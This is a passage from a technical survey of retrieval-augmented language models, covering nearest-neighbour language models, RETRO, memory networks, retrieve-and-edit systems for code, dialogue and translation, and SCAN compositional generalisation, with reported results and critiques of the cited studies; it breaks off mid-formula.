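Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, used neighbours to predict one token at a time. Their nearest-neighbour language model starts with an ordinary trained network. It runs the network over the training text once and, at every position, stores the network's vector for the preceding context together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it retrieves the stored contexts whose vectors are closest to the current one, and each votes for the token that followed it. If the $i$-th neighbour is at squared distance $d_i$ and was followed by $w_i$, then

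$$p_{\text{NN}}(w) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, w_i = w} e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}, \qquad p(w) = \lambda\, p_{\text{NN}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(w)$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the network's own prediction and $\lambda$ is the weight of the vote. There is no editor, and the network needs no further training.

Suppose the text so far is "The food is not worth the", and the system retrieves four contexts:

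| Next word in the store | Squared distance | Weight | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| price | 1.0 | 0.368 | 47% |
| drama | 1.5 | 0.223 | 29% |
| price | 2.0 | 0.135 | 17% |
| wait | 3.0 | 0.050 | 6% |

"Price" gets 65% of the vote. If the network gives it a probability of 0.30 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, its probability in the mixture is 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.30, or about 0.39. No neighbour votes for "calories", so its probability falls by a quarter, for example from 0.05 to 0.0375.

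Khandelwal and colleagues tested this on WikiText-103, which contains 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, retrieving 1,024 neighbours for each prediction. Perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12, and to 15.79 when the model could also look up recent contexts in the document it was predicting. On a collection of books, retrieving neighbours lowered perplexity from 11.89 to 10.89.

They also enlarged the store without retraining the network. A network trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on about 3 billion tokens had 15.17. Giving the first network a store built from all 3 billion tokens reduced its perplexity to 13.73, lower than the second network's. Hao and colleagues also found that a larger store improved their translation systems when the trained parameters stayed the same.

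### Why the vote helps

The improvement in perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 is puzzling, because the store contained only text on which the network had already trained. To test whether the network had not memorised enough of that text, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second network until it predicted the training text perfectly, then mixed its predictions with those of the first. This lowered perplexity on the validation set by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 when they used the retrieved neighbours instead. They concluded that recognising similar contexts may be easier than predicting the next word.

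Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found that much of the gain doesn't require a store. The last block of a transformer has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The network normally predicts from the feed-forward layer's output, whereas the neighbour search compares vectors taken from between the two layers. Xu and colleagues trained a second output layer to predict the next token from these vectors, and mixed its predictions with the original ones. Perplexity fell from 21.75 to 20.35, compared with 19.10 for the best version with a store. By their estimate, the second output layer recovered about 55% of the gain.

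They could not reproduce the rest of the gain without a store. Giving the second output layer several vectors for each word brought no consistent improvement, but the store became steadily more useful as it grew from 5% to 100% of its full size. Averaging with another independently trained network doesn't explain the gain either, since the neighbours still helped when the system already included such a network.

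An imprecise search unexpectedly worked better than an exact one. Comparing each context with 150 million stored vectors is slow, so the system compresses the vectors and searches only the most promising clusters. This gave a perplexity of 19.17, compared with 19.74 for exact neighbours and distances. Xu and colleagues suggest that the imprecision prevents overfitting, since the store and the network are both built from the same text.

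Some of this difference is due to temperature, the number by which the distances are divided. Its default value of 1 happened to suit the imprecise distances. With the best temperature for each setting, exact distances did better than imprecise ones on the full store, which agrees with an earlier finding by Khandelwal and colleagues. Choosing neighbours by exact search still did slightly worse than choosing them by approximate search.

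Xu and colleagues also found that neighbours help less when the underlying network is larger. They tested networks of 82 million to 774 million parameters, all tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about how much neighbours would help a modern language model.

### Lower perplexity without better text

In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), Wang, Song and colleagues tested whether the lower perplexity leads to better writing. They gave a small GPT-2 model the first 100 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had it write the next 150, with and without neighbours. Neighbours reduced the model's perplexity on held-out text from 14.8 to 12.6, but automatic measures of the generated text were mixed. With neighbours, the text's distribution was slightly closer to that of human writing, but the text was less predictable to a larger language model,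 whose perplexity on it rose from 13.1 to 14.8. The people and places it named matched those in the real continuation no better than without neighbours.

Three professional teachers and editors also compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred the version without neighbours 51% of the time, and all three agreed on only 17 pairs. A sample this small could miss a modest difference, but it shows no improvement to match the 15% fall in perplexity.

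Part of the explanation is that neighbours improved the prediction of only 42% of tokens and worsened the other 58%. Perplexity can still fall, because the possible losses are much smaller than the possible gains. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the largest possible loss is 0.29 nats, which occurs when the neighbours give the correct token zero probability. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, a test passage about the Gallipoli campaign matched a training passage almost word for word. The network gave the correct next word a probability of 0.025, and the neighbours gave it 0.995. The mixture gives it 0.27, a gain of 2.4 nats, enough to offset eight of the largest losses. But a reader of generated text may notice the many slightly worse choices more than the occasional excellent one.

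The neighbours also became less useful as the generated text got longer. The predictions based on them spread over more words, and did so faster than the network's own predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generated text becomes less like anything in the store. Perplexity can't reveal this problem, because it measures each prediction after real text rather than generated text.

### Rare words

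Khandelwal and colleagues reported that neighbours helped most with rare patterns, such as names and facts, but they based this on individual examples. The main evidence against this claim comes from Nishida, Morishita and colleagues' *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025). They used a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and a store built from WikiText-103, and grouped test tokens by how often each appeared in the store. For tokens that appeared more than about 100,000 times, the average probability the neighbours gave the correct token was comparable to or higher than the network's. For rarer tokens it was lower than the network's, and the difference was especially large for tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times.

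For example, "song" appeared 67,141 times in the store. When it was the correct word, the neighbours gave it an average probability of 0.525, compared with 0.421 from the network. "FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, appeared six times, and its average probability when correct was 0.029 from the neighbours and 0.320 from the network.

Rare tokens are hard to retrieve. Even with 1,024 neighbours, a token that appeared fewer than ten times was missing from the retrieved set more than half the time. Its stored contexts are widely scattered, and the nearest context to each one usually belongs to a different token. Compression also distorts the vectors of rare tokens more than those of common ones.

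However, the averages don't prove that neighbours raise perplexity on rare words. Suppose a rare word occurs twice in the test text. The network gives it probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001, and the neighbours give it 0 and 0.3. The neighbours' average is half the network's, but mixing them in changes the two probabilities to 0.45 and 0.076, which lowers perplexity on these occurrences from 41 to 5.4. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that average probability and perplexity can behave differently.

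They also moved documents with many rare phrases from the training set to a new test set. Neighbours reduced perplexity by 25% on the standard test set, from 14.37 to 10.74, and by 9% on the new one, from 17.30 to 15.68. The new test set has both more rare words and less overlap with the store, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, found that neighbours do help with rare words in a test of grammar. They gave models pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and counted how often the model gave the grammatical one the higher probability. Random guessing would score 0.50. For the same size of GPT-2 model, the scores without and with neighbours were:

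| Type of sentence | Frequent words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| Questions with "who", "what" etc. | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| Relative clauses | 0.89 → 0.95 | 0.41 → 0.70 |

The gap between frequent and rare words narrowed in all three rows, most for relative clauses, from 48 points to 25. A smaller model trained on child-directed speech also improved mainly on rare words. But the reported search settings probably favour this result, since Liu and Kim chose them because they gave general gains on rare words.

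The two studies define rarity differently. Nishida and colleagues measure how common the predicted token is, while Liu and Kim average the frequency of all the content words in a sentence. A sentence with rare nouns may still depend for its grammaticality on a common word such as "is" or "are", which has plenty of examples in the store. The results are compatible because neighbours may help a model handle the grammar around a rare word without helping it predict the word itself.

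Grammatical structure also mattered more than meaning in Liu and Kim's retrieval tests. Retrieving sentences by word meaning alone mostly did not help. For rare words, randomly chosen sentences with the same structure as the test sentence helped at least as much as similar sentences without that structure. This resembles He and colleagues' finding that a small set of prototypes works mainly by providing sentence patterns.

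### Overlap between the test text and the store

The larger a retrieval model's store, the greater the risk that it gets a low perplexity by looking up the test passages. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues introduced RETRO, a language model that trains with retrieval from the start. It splits text into chunks of 64 tokens, retrieves similar chunks and the text that followed them, and attends to these as it generates the next chunk.

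Borgeaud and colleagues measured overlap as the longest run of tokens that a test chunk shared with any of its ten nearest training chunks, divided by the length of the test chunk. They recomputed the model's score using only test chunks below a chosen level of overlap. Retrieval helped less when overlap was lower, but it still helped on chunks that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with their neighbours. They took this as evidence that RETRO does more than copy.

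In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues objected that a chunk with only short matches can still contain many tokens that the model could copy. They rebuilt RETRO with 425 million parameters and 52 billion tokens of text, and measured overlap for each token. For example, if a retrieved chunk contains "is not worth the price" and the test text reads "was not worth the price", the overlap is 1 for "not", 2 for "worth", 3 for "the" and 4 for "price". It is 0 for "was" if that word appears nowhere in the retrieved chunks.

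Retrieval reduced the average loss by 11%, with reductions from 3% on Wikipedia to 42% on program code. Almost all of the reduction came from tokens with some overlap. For tokens with none, retrieval sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the total was slightly negative. With retrieval, the loss on tokens with an overlap of five was only 6% of the loss on tokens with none.

The test setup may have exaggerated the role of overlap. The system could retrieve from the validation set as well as the training set, though not from the document it was predicting. The comparison model was the same network with its retrieval layers removed rather than a model trained without retrieval, but Borgeaud and colleagues had found little difference between the two.

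Copying also doesn't always mean that the test is contaminated. An editor that keeps "not worth the" from its prototype is using overlapping tokens, as it should. The concern is long matches, where the model reproduces a passage it could simply look up. Norlund and colleagues found that even short matches reduce the loss substantially, so removing long duplicates would not remove all the benefit of copying. But their results make it unlikely that RETRO combines retrieved text with information stored in its parameters to predict words that the retrieved text doesn't contain.

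### Replacing the store with a network

The store of context vectors for WikiText-103 takes up nearly 500 GB, even for the smallest GPT-2 model. Two systems from 2025 replace such a store with a second network trained to reproduce the prediction the nearest neighbours would give.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, run the neighbour search once over the training text and save each resulting distribution. They exclude each context from its own neighbours, for the same reason that a sentence must not be its own prototype. They then train a small transformer to match the saved distributions and to predict the actual next token, weighting the two goals equally. In use, the system mixes the small transformer's predictions with the main model's and performs no search.

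They tested one such network, with 124 million parameters, alongside GPT-2 models of four sizes on WikiText-103:

| Added to the main model | 124M | 345M | 774M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.89 | 18.29 | 15.80 | 14.39 |
| Nearest neighbours | 15.62 | 12.95 | 12.21 | 11.30 |
| Imitating network | 13.36 | 12.25 | 11.53 | 10.93 |
| Further training on the text | 14.76 | 12.78 | 11.10 | 10.16 |

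The imitating network beat the neighbour search at every model size. It had an advantage with the smaller models because it learned from a store built with the largest one. It had also been trained on WikiText-103 before it began to imitate. The comparison doesn't include a similar network trained without the imitation step, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from imitating the vote and how much from adding a second trained network.

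Further training of the main model on the same text also worked better than the neighbour search at every size. Khandelwal and colleagues found the opposite with 3 billion tokens. The two experiments used different networks, amounts of text and training procedures, so neither shows which approach is better in general.

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, use a simpler network that has no attention layers and takes as input only the main model's vector for the current context. They report that a 4 GB version with 1 billion parameters can replace a 40 TB store covering 5 billion tokens. The network produces its first token 5.6 times as fast as the neighbour search.

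They also report that perplexity improves faster with model size when part of the system is this kind of memory, with a scaling exponent 17.5% larger on WikiText-103. The difference in perplexity itself is much smaller. Their fitted curves give realistic values if size is measured in billions of parameters. At a total size of 1.5 billion, the curves predict a perplexity of 9.4 with the memory and 9.6 without it. At 248 million, the model without the memory does slightly better, with a predicted 12.4 compared with 12.7.

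Cao and colleagues also tested both kinds of memory on nine classification tasks, including sentiment and topic. Average accuracy was 67.5% for the unmodified model, 67.2% with nearest neighbours and 69.8% with the imitating network. Further training reduced the average to 60.8%, although it gave the lowest perplexity for the two largest models.

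## Benchmarks with trained editors: code, dialogue and translation

Tasks with a correct answer, such as writing code, test editing more directly than perplexity does, especially when researchers compare a system that edits the prototype with one that returns it unchanged and one that writes from scratch. Hashimoto and colleagues made this comparison for code in 2018.

### Completing Python functions

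The first benchmark was the completion task with 76,000 Python functions, which was also used to compare retrievers. The model that generated code from scratch had the same architecture and training as the editor.

| System | BLEU | Average run of correct tokens | Longest run of correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 19.2 | 2.5 | 10.6 |
| Retrieval alone | 29.9 | 4.7 | 13.5 |
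| Retrieval and editing | 34.7 | 5.8 | 17.6 |

Retrieval alone accounts for 10.7 of the 15.5 BLEU points between the top and bottom rows. Editing contributed a larger share of the gain in the longest run, 4.1 of 7 tokens. A single wrong variable name ends a run, and an editor may be able to fix it.

Retrieval could also do better because GitHub contains many copies of the same code. Hashimoto and colleagues removed duplicate files and duplicate function-description pairs, and they never split a repository between the training and test sets. Retrieval still beat generating code from scratch by a wide margin, so exact copies can't be the main reason. But these filters would miss functions that someone had copied and slightly changed, which also favour retrieval.

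The editor also can't supply information that the description leaves out. In one example, the retriever found a function with a suitable conditional check. The description didn't specify the right condition, so the editor kept the structure and filled in a generic check, `if not b_data`. The model that wrote from scratch produced a generic function with no conditional.

The networks were small and learned Python only from these 76,000 functions, so the results are a poor guide to how much retrieval would help a modern model already trained on a large amount of public code.

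### Hearthstone cards

The second benchmark has 533 cards from the computer game Hearthstone. The system reads a card's description and properties and has to write the Python class that implements the card.

| System | BLEU | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 60.4 | 1.5% |
| Retrieval alone | 62.5 | 0.0% |
| Earlier model with specialised copying | 65.6 | 4.5% |
| Retrieval and editing | 70.0 | 9.1% |
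| Best syntax-tree model | 79.2 | 22.7% |

Retrieval alone had a higher BLEU score than generating from scratch, although it got no cards right. The classes share so much standard code that returning the wrong card still gets most of the possible BLEU score.

Unlike in the Python results, most of the gain here came after retrieval. Editing scored 9.6 points higher than writing from scratch and 7.5 points higher than retrieval alone. But the scores for writing from scratch and retrieval alone come from an earlier paper that used a different retriever, so some of the 7.5 points may be due to better retrieval.

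The editor still did much worse than the syntax-tree models, which build a program as a tree of grammatical units instead of a string of tokens. Retrieval can be combined with syntax trees, and Hashimoto and colleagues mention later work that improved a syntax-tree model by retrieving pieces of trees.

The editor worked well on a card called Spellbreaker, whose "battlecry", an effect that occurs when someone plays the card, silences another minion. The retriever returned Dark Iron Dwarf, a card of the same type whose battlecry changes another minion's attack. The editor changed the name, replaced the attack change with `Silence`, and corrected one of the minion's statistics from 4 to 3. Its output differed from the correct program only by omitting a line that sets the minion type to "none". That is the default, so the program would behave identically, but exact-match scoring counts it as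 wrong.

### Ignoring the prototype or copying too much

A message in a conversation can have many good replies, unlike a coding task, which has a more or less correct answer. Han, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving the Exemplar-based Generation for Open-domain Conversation*, argue that this causes two opposite failures. If the prototypes in training are replies to similar messages, they usually look nothing like the true reply, so the editor learns to ignore them. If the prototypes are the true reply or close to it, the editor learns to copy whatever prototype it receives.

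In one example, two people are discussing how quickly time passes at a busy job, and the retrieved reply is "It's hard to get anything done with coworkers around." An editor trained on retrieved replies made no use of this and generated a question about hobbies such as gardening. Another editor, which had received the true reply in half of its training cases, generated "anything done with coworkers gets to get done with anything".

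Training the retriever and editor together made things worse. Han and colleagues tried this with a system designed to retrieve facts, and its editor also ignored the retrieved replies. This left the retriever without a useful training signal, and it came to give every candidate almost the same score.

### Training on the true reply some of the time

One remedy for an editor that ignores its prototypes is to replace the retrieved reply with the true one in some training cases. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) did this in half of cases in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, and asked people which of two chatbots they would rather talk to for a long conversation.

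In the first test, people preferred the editor to a model that wrote from scratch by 60% to 40%. But they preferred unedited retrieval to both, by 60% to 40% over the editor and 67% to 33% over writing from scratch. Only the 67% to 33% difference was statistically significant.

Roller and colleagues then required the two generating models to write at least 20 tokens per reply. In conversations with people, both now beat retrieval by about 70% to 30%, while the editor's lead over writing from scratch, at 56% to 44%, was not significant. In new conversations without the minimum length, the editor's lead was significant. The prototype therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing short, dull replies, and the minimum length did this almost as well. With a much larger generator of 2.7 billion parameters, writing from scratch beat Google's Meena chatbot 75% of the time, compared with 70%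 for the editor.

Nekvinda and Dušek (2022), in *AARGH! End-to-end Retrieval-Generation for Task-Oriented Dialog*, tested two different fractions on conversations about booking hotels, trains and restaurants. The three systems with retrieval in this table use the same retriever design:

| System | BLEU | Replies copied word for word | Task success | Different three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
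| Writing from scratch | 18.6 | – | 66.4% | 3,209 |
| Retrieval alone | 12.8 | 100% | 58.3% | 22,457 |
| Editor, true reply in 5% of cases | 17.5 | 16.2% | 70.3% | 8,152 |
| Editor, true reply in 40% of cases | 11.9 | 89.3% | 71.3% | 19,436 |

Task success is the share of conversations in which the system found something suitable and gave the user all the requested details. The 40% editor changed only about a tenth of the retrieved replies, but its success rate was 13 points higher than with retrieval alone. A single missing detail can make a conversation fail, so correcting a few replies can raise the success rate considerably.

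Copying is also safer here than in open conversation, because the replies contain placeholders such as "[name]" and "[ref]" that another part of the system fills in. But it still caused errors that the success rate didn't reflect. When a user asked for a taxi to Yippee Noodle Bar, a system that had been trained on the true reply in 40% of cases copied a reply that asked for the destination.

Five linguists ranked replies from versions of the system in which the retriever and editor share a network. The mean rank, where 1 is best, was 1.91 for the 5% version, 2.03 for writing from scratch and 2.3 for the 40% version. Only the 40% version differed significantly from the others. The linguists ranked it last 24.6% of the time and the 5% version last 6.1% of the time.

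*Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) describes a system whose developers tried the remedy without success and then abandoned editing. The system returns a retrieved reply when it finds a suitable one and otherwise writes its own.

### Choosing better prototypes for training

Han and colleagues instead changed which replies the editor sees in training. They search for replies similar to the true one, as Wu and colleagues did, and replace near-copies with random replies. Some of the remaining replies still don't fit the conversation. For a question about what kind of animals someone looks after, the search might return "He works with various people" because the true reply begins "I work with a variety of animals". The method therefore weights each prototype $z$ by how well it suits the conversation $c$, and trains the editor to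 increase

$$\log \sum_{z} p_{\text{ret}}(z \mid c)\; p_{\text{edit}}(r \mid c, z)$$

where $r$ is the true reply. The reply about people gets a weight of about 0, so it has almost no effect on training. "I work with lots of different animals" gets 0.3.

To measure the two failures, they computed the perplexity of the true reply when the prototype was the true reply and when it was a similar reply. They also measured how much the editor copied, using a version of BLEU that compares the output with its prototype on a scale of 0 to 1.

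| Prototypes in training | Perplexity, given the true reply | Perplexity, given a similar reply | Overlap with the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 13.8 | – |
| Retrieved replies | 8.5 | 13.4 | 0.03 |
| True reply in half of cases | 3.1 | 17.0 | 0.32 |
| Similar replies, filtered and weighted | 4.9 | 11.5 | 0.10 |
| The same without removing near-copies | 1.7 | 32.9 | 0.33 |

An editor trained with retrieved replies as prototypes hardly used them. When the true reply was the prototype in half of the training cases, the editor became so dependent on it that giving it a merely similar reply worked worse than giving it no prototype. Removing near-copies was the most important part of the new method, since perplexity almost tripled without it.

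This test favours the new method, though, because it finds the similar replies by searching with the true reply. A working chatbot can't do that, so the human judgements are more informative. Excluding ties, judges found the new method's replies more appropriate than those written from scratch in 57.7% of comparisons, a statistically significant difference. They preferred it to the editor that had trained on the true reply in half of cases only 53.2% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

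### Reducing the reply to a skeleton

Another way to prevent excessive copying is to delete unsuitable words from the retrieved reply before passing it to the editor. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2018) do this in *Skeleton-to-Response*. Suppose the new message is "Do you like banana" and the retriever finds "Do you like apple", with the reply "Yes, apple is my favorite". A network compares the two messages and blanks out "apple" in the reply, and the editor fills in the rest.

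The training data doesn't include skeletons, so Cai and colleagues construct them. They find the longest sequence of words that the retrieved reply and the true reply share in the same order, ignoring common words such as "the". They keep these words and replace the rest of the retrieved reply with blanks.

They tested the method on the same Chinese discussion data as Wu and colleagues. Three people rated replies from 1 (hardly valid) to 5 (informative), with these average scores:

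| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | 2.09 |
| Retrieval with reranking | 2.52 |
| Editor given the whole reply | 2.58 |
| Editor with the edit vector of Wu and colleagues | 2.59 |
| Skeleton, trained jointly with the editor | 2.61 |
| Skeleton, trained with a reward | 2.75 |

The last system was significantly better than all the others, but it had the advantage of being trained with a reward for convincing replies, which came from a separate network that had learned to recognise human ones. The jointly trained version had no such reward and scored only 0.03 higher than the editor with the whole reply, so the gain from the skeleton alone may be small.

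A skeleton can also remove private information. One retrieved reply contained someone's messaging ID, which the skeleton left out, and the editor wrote a new invitation to get in touch.

Giving the editor several skeletons at once reduced the score from 2.75 to 1.98, which is below retrieval alone. Cai and colleagues explain that the retrieved replies were too varied and the editor had no basis for choosing among them. If one reply accepts an invitation and another declines it, a mixture of the two makes no sense. The comparison also favours the single-skeleton system, because it writes a reply from each retrieved pair and keeps the most probable one, while the system with many skeletons writes only one reply.

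### Poor matches

Cai and colleagues applied no similarity filter at test time, so the retrieved messages were often only loosely related to the new one. The skeleton system's advantage over reranked retrieval and over the edit vector was largest when the two messages had little in common. Its replies also moved further from the prototype as the match got worse, as they should, while an editor that received the whole reply stayed closer to the prototype.

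This is evidence that skeletons make an editor more robust to poor retrieval, but only to the kinds of mismatch that a search engine produces. A stricter test would use random replies as prototypes and check that the output was no worse than without a prototype. An editor that ignored its prototypes would pass, so the test would also need to measure how much good prototypes help.

### Translating with retrieved sentences or retrieved words

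Varied prototypes are less of a problem in translation, because the source sentence largely determines the output. Suppose the source sentence is "The agreement enters into force on 1 June", and the translation memory contains the same sentence with "1 May" and its German translation. In both the single-encoder and dual-encoder designs, attention lets the decoder reuse the German wording, but the decoder has to learn which German word corresponds to "May" and replace it.

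Token-level search works like a nearest-neighbour language model, except that the stored vectors come from a trained translation model and represent the source sentence as well as the translation so far. It requires no editor training, and each word can draw on different stored sentences, but the system has to search for every word instead of once per sentence.

Tokarchuk, Troshin and Niculae (2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of retrieval in *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation*. Both models in this table were trained on news. The first four rows use a German-to-English model with a store of text of the same kind as the test set. The last row uses a Romanian-to-English model with its own training data as the store. COMET scores come from a network trained to predict human ratings of translations. Each pair of figures gives the result without retrieval,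 then with it.

| Test text | Stored tokens | BLEU | COMET | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5.7 million | 40.4 → 55.0 | 83.1 → 84.4 | 91 → 55 |
| Law | 18.4 million | 45.8 → 61.0 | 85.2 → 87.0 | 90 → 17 |
| Computing | 3.1 million | 37.6 → 45.1 | 82.1 → 83.1 | 70 → 51 |
| Koran | 0.5 million | 16.9 → 20.8 | 72.5 → 72.4 | 89 → 62 |
| News (Romanian) | 21 million | 31.5 → 32.4 | 79.0 → 79.9 | 75 → 12 |

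Retrieval raised BLEU most for medical and legal text, where standard phrases recur and the store contains wording that is probably rare in a news model's training data. The gain was much smaller for Romanian, where the model had already trained on everything in the store. These rows also differ in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of closer matches.

The two scores also diverge for the Koran, where BLEU rose by 3.9 points but COMET fell slightly. Retrieval may have brought the wording closer to the reference translation without improving the meaning.

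### Faster search

Most of the lost speed comes from the search. The system sorts the store into 2,048 clusters and searches only the nearest few, which works best when the clusters are about the same size. Tokarchuk and colleagues measure how uneven they are with the imbalance factor

$$\text{IF} = K \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(\frac{N_i}{N}\right)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of clusters, $N_i$ is the size of cluster $i$ and $N$ is the size of the whole store. Equal clusters give a factor of 1. If one of four clusters holds 70% of the vectors and the others 10% each, the factor is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03), or 2.08. A search of one cluster then examines about twice as many vectors on average as it would with equal clusters, because new vectors tend to fall in the crowded one.

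In the Romanian store, Tokarchuk and colleagues reduced the factor from 68 to 11 by briefly fine-tuning the last layers of the translation model so that its vectors point in more varied directions. Speed rose from 12 to 53 tokens per second, compared with 75 without retrieval, and BLEU rose from 32.4 to 32.6. On legal text, speed rose from 17 to 41 tokens per second.

On the legal development set, ordinary fine-tuning alone raised speed from 16 to 28 tokens per second, and spreading out the vectors raised it further, to 40.

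### Borrowing from related languages

Languages with little translated text have small stores, which limits what the search can find. Stap's doctoral thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2025), tests whether these languages can use the stores of other languages. The chapter on this method first appeared in 2023. A single model translates from all the languages and tends to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning, so a search with a Belarusian sentence can find English words in a store built from Ukrainian-English translations.

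The experiments used TED talks in 51 languages, all translated into English. With each language's own store, average BLEU rose from 23.4 to 27.0, and every language improved. This contrasts with the earlier finding that retrieval reduced translation quality when data were scarce. In that earlier work, the systems had to learn both to translate and to use retrieved pairs from the reduced data, whereas Stap's model had already been trained to translate on a much larger collection and only the store was small.

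The gains were still smaller for small stores. The four Slavic languages with fewer than a million stored tokens gained 2.3 points on average, compared with 4.5 for the other eight. Stap then tried the stores of other languages in the same group:

| Source language | Own stored tokens | No store | Own store | Best other store | Combined store for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 116,000 | 19.2 | 20.9 | 22.4 (Ukrainian) | 23.1 |
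| Bosnian | 146,000 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 (Croatian) | 37.2 |
| Norwegian | 411,000 | 42.8 | 45.6 | 46.7 (Danish) | 47.7 |
| Georgian | 332,000 | 10.8 | 14.7 | 12.9 (Greek) | 15.2 |
| German | 4.5 million | 31.7 | 36.9 | 36.0 (Dutch) | 37.1 |

For Belarusian, Bosnian and Norwegian, a larger store from a closely related language worked better than their own store. The Croatian store helped Bosnian more than the larger Russian one did, so size alone doesn't explain this. Georgian did better with its own small store, since the other languages in its group belong to different families. German already had a large store and gained little from the others.

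The Greek, Armenian and Albanian stores each raised the Georgian score by about two points, even though none of these languages is related to Georgian. All the stores contain English from TED talks, so some of the benefit probably comes from matching the style and vocabulary of the test set.

A store that combined all 51 languages had 125 million entries and was slow to search. A store of only Slavic languages was a quarter of the size and 5.3 times as fast, and it improved Belarusian translation by 0.6 BLEU points over the full store. When the full store was used to translate Norwegian, 23% of the retrieved words came from the five Germanic languages, which make up only 10% of the store. The search therefore favoured related languages even in the full store, which helps explain why removing the others lowered the Norwegian score by only 0.1 points.

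## Controlled tests of compositional generalisation

The retrieval systems in these benchmarks usually had something close to the right answer in their stores. Tests of compositional generalisation deliberately remove these close matches. The best known is SCAN, from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), which pairs simple English commands with sequences of actions. "Run twice" becomes RUN RUN, and "walk left" becomes LTURN WALK, where LTURN is a left turn. According to *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021), combining four verbs with different modifiers gives about 27,000 examples, and models typically do well when these are split randomly between training and test.

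Two other ways of dividing the data are much harder:

- In the "jump" split, the training set has all the commands without "jump", plus the one-word command "jump". The test set has all the longer commands that contain "jump".
- In the "around right" split, which comes from Loula, Baroni and Lake's *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), the training set has commands such as "walk around left" and "walk right" but none that contain "around right". To walk around left is to turn left and walk, four times over.

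Ordinary recurrent networks score 0 on both. Lake and Baroni linked the failure to the vector a network learns for a new verb. Loula and colleagues explain that this vector doesn't resemble those of familiar verbs, so the network doesn't apply what it has learned about "run" to the new verb.

Akyürek and colleagues use a retrieve-and-edit model to supply the missing examples. An editor generates new pairs of commands and actions, a filter keeps those that contain something rare, and an ordinary recurrent encoder-decoder trains on the enlarged dataset. The final model takes only the command as input, without prototypes.

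### From two prototypes to a new example

The editor writes a command and then its actions as one sequence. Suppose its prototypes are:

- "look and run twice", with the actions LOOK RUN RUN
- "jump", with the action JUMP

The editor should produce "look and jump twice", with the actions LOOK JUMP JUMP. Its training data never includes "jump" in a longer command, but it has many examples with other verbs, such as producing "look and walk twice" from "look and run twice" and "walk". From these the editor can learn to replace a verb in the first prototype with the verb from the second.

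Copying makes this possible. In the general design, separate encoders read the two prototypes and the output so far, and the probability of the next token is a mixture of four distributions:

$$P(w) = g_0\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + g_{\text{out}} \sum_{i:\,o_i = w} a_i + g_1 \sum_{j:\,u_j = w} b_j + g_2 \sum_{j:\,v_j = w} c_j$$

The $o_i$ are the tokens already written, the $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the tokens of the two prototypes, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the attention weights on them. The four gates $g$ sum to 1, and the network recomputes them at every step.

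Suppose the editor has written "look and". The g weights are 0.05 for the vocabulary, 0.05 for its own output, 0.3 for the first prototype and 0.6 for the second. The attention weight on "run" in the first prototype is 0.9, and the weight on "jump" in the second is 0.95. The vocabulary distribution gives "run" a probability of 0.2 and "jump" almost nothing. The total probability is therefore about 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 for "jump" and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.28 for "run". For the next word, the gate must shift its weight back to the first prototype, which supplies "twice". The editor produces the actions in the same way, taking LOOK from the first prototype and both JUMPs from the second.

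For SCAN, Akyürek and colleagues simplify this design. The editor uses a single distribution over vocabulary words and prototype positions, much like the special copy tokens of Hashimoto and colleagues, and it doesn't copy from its own output. During training, they randomly switch off half the vocabulary entries at each step, which pushes the editor towards copying.

### Keeping only examples with something rare

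Resampling offsets the imbalances of the training set by discarding generated examples that have no rare tokens. For a generated example $d$ with tokens $d^1, d^2, \dots$, the weight is

$$u(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \min_t p(d^t) < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p(d^t)$ is the share of training examples that contain the token and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. If eight of 1,000 training words carry the tag for future tense, that tag has a share of 0.8%. With a threshold of 1%, every generated word tagged as future would pass. One version of the paper prints a product over tokens instead of a minimum, which would require every token to be rare, but its description in words matches the formula here.

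The final model then maximises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p(y \mid x) \; + \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \tilde p}\left[u(x,y)\,\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

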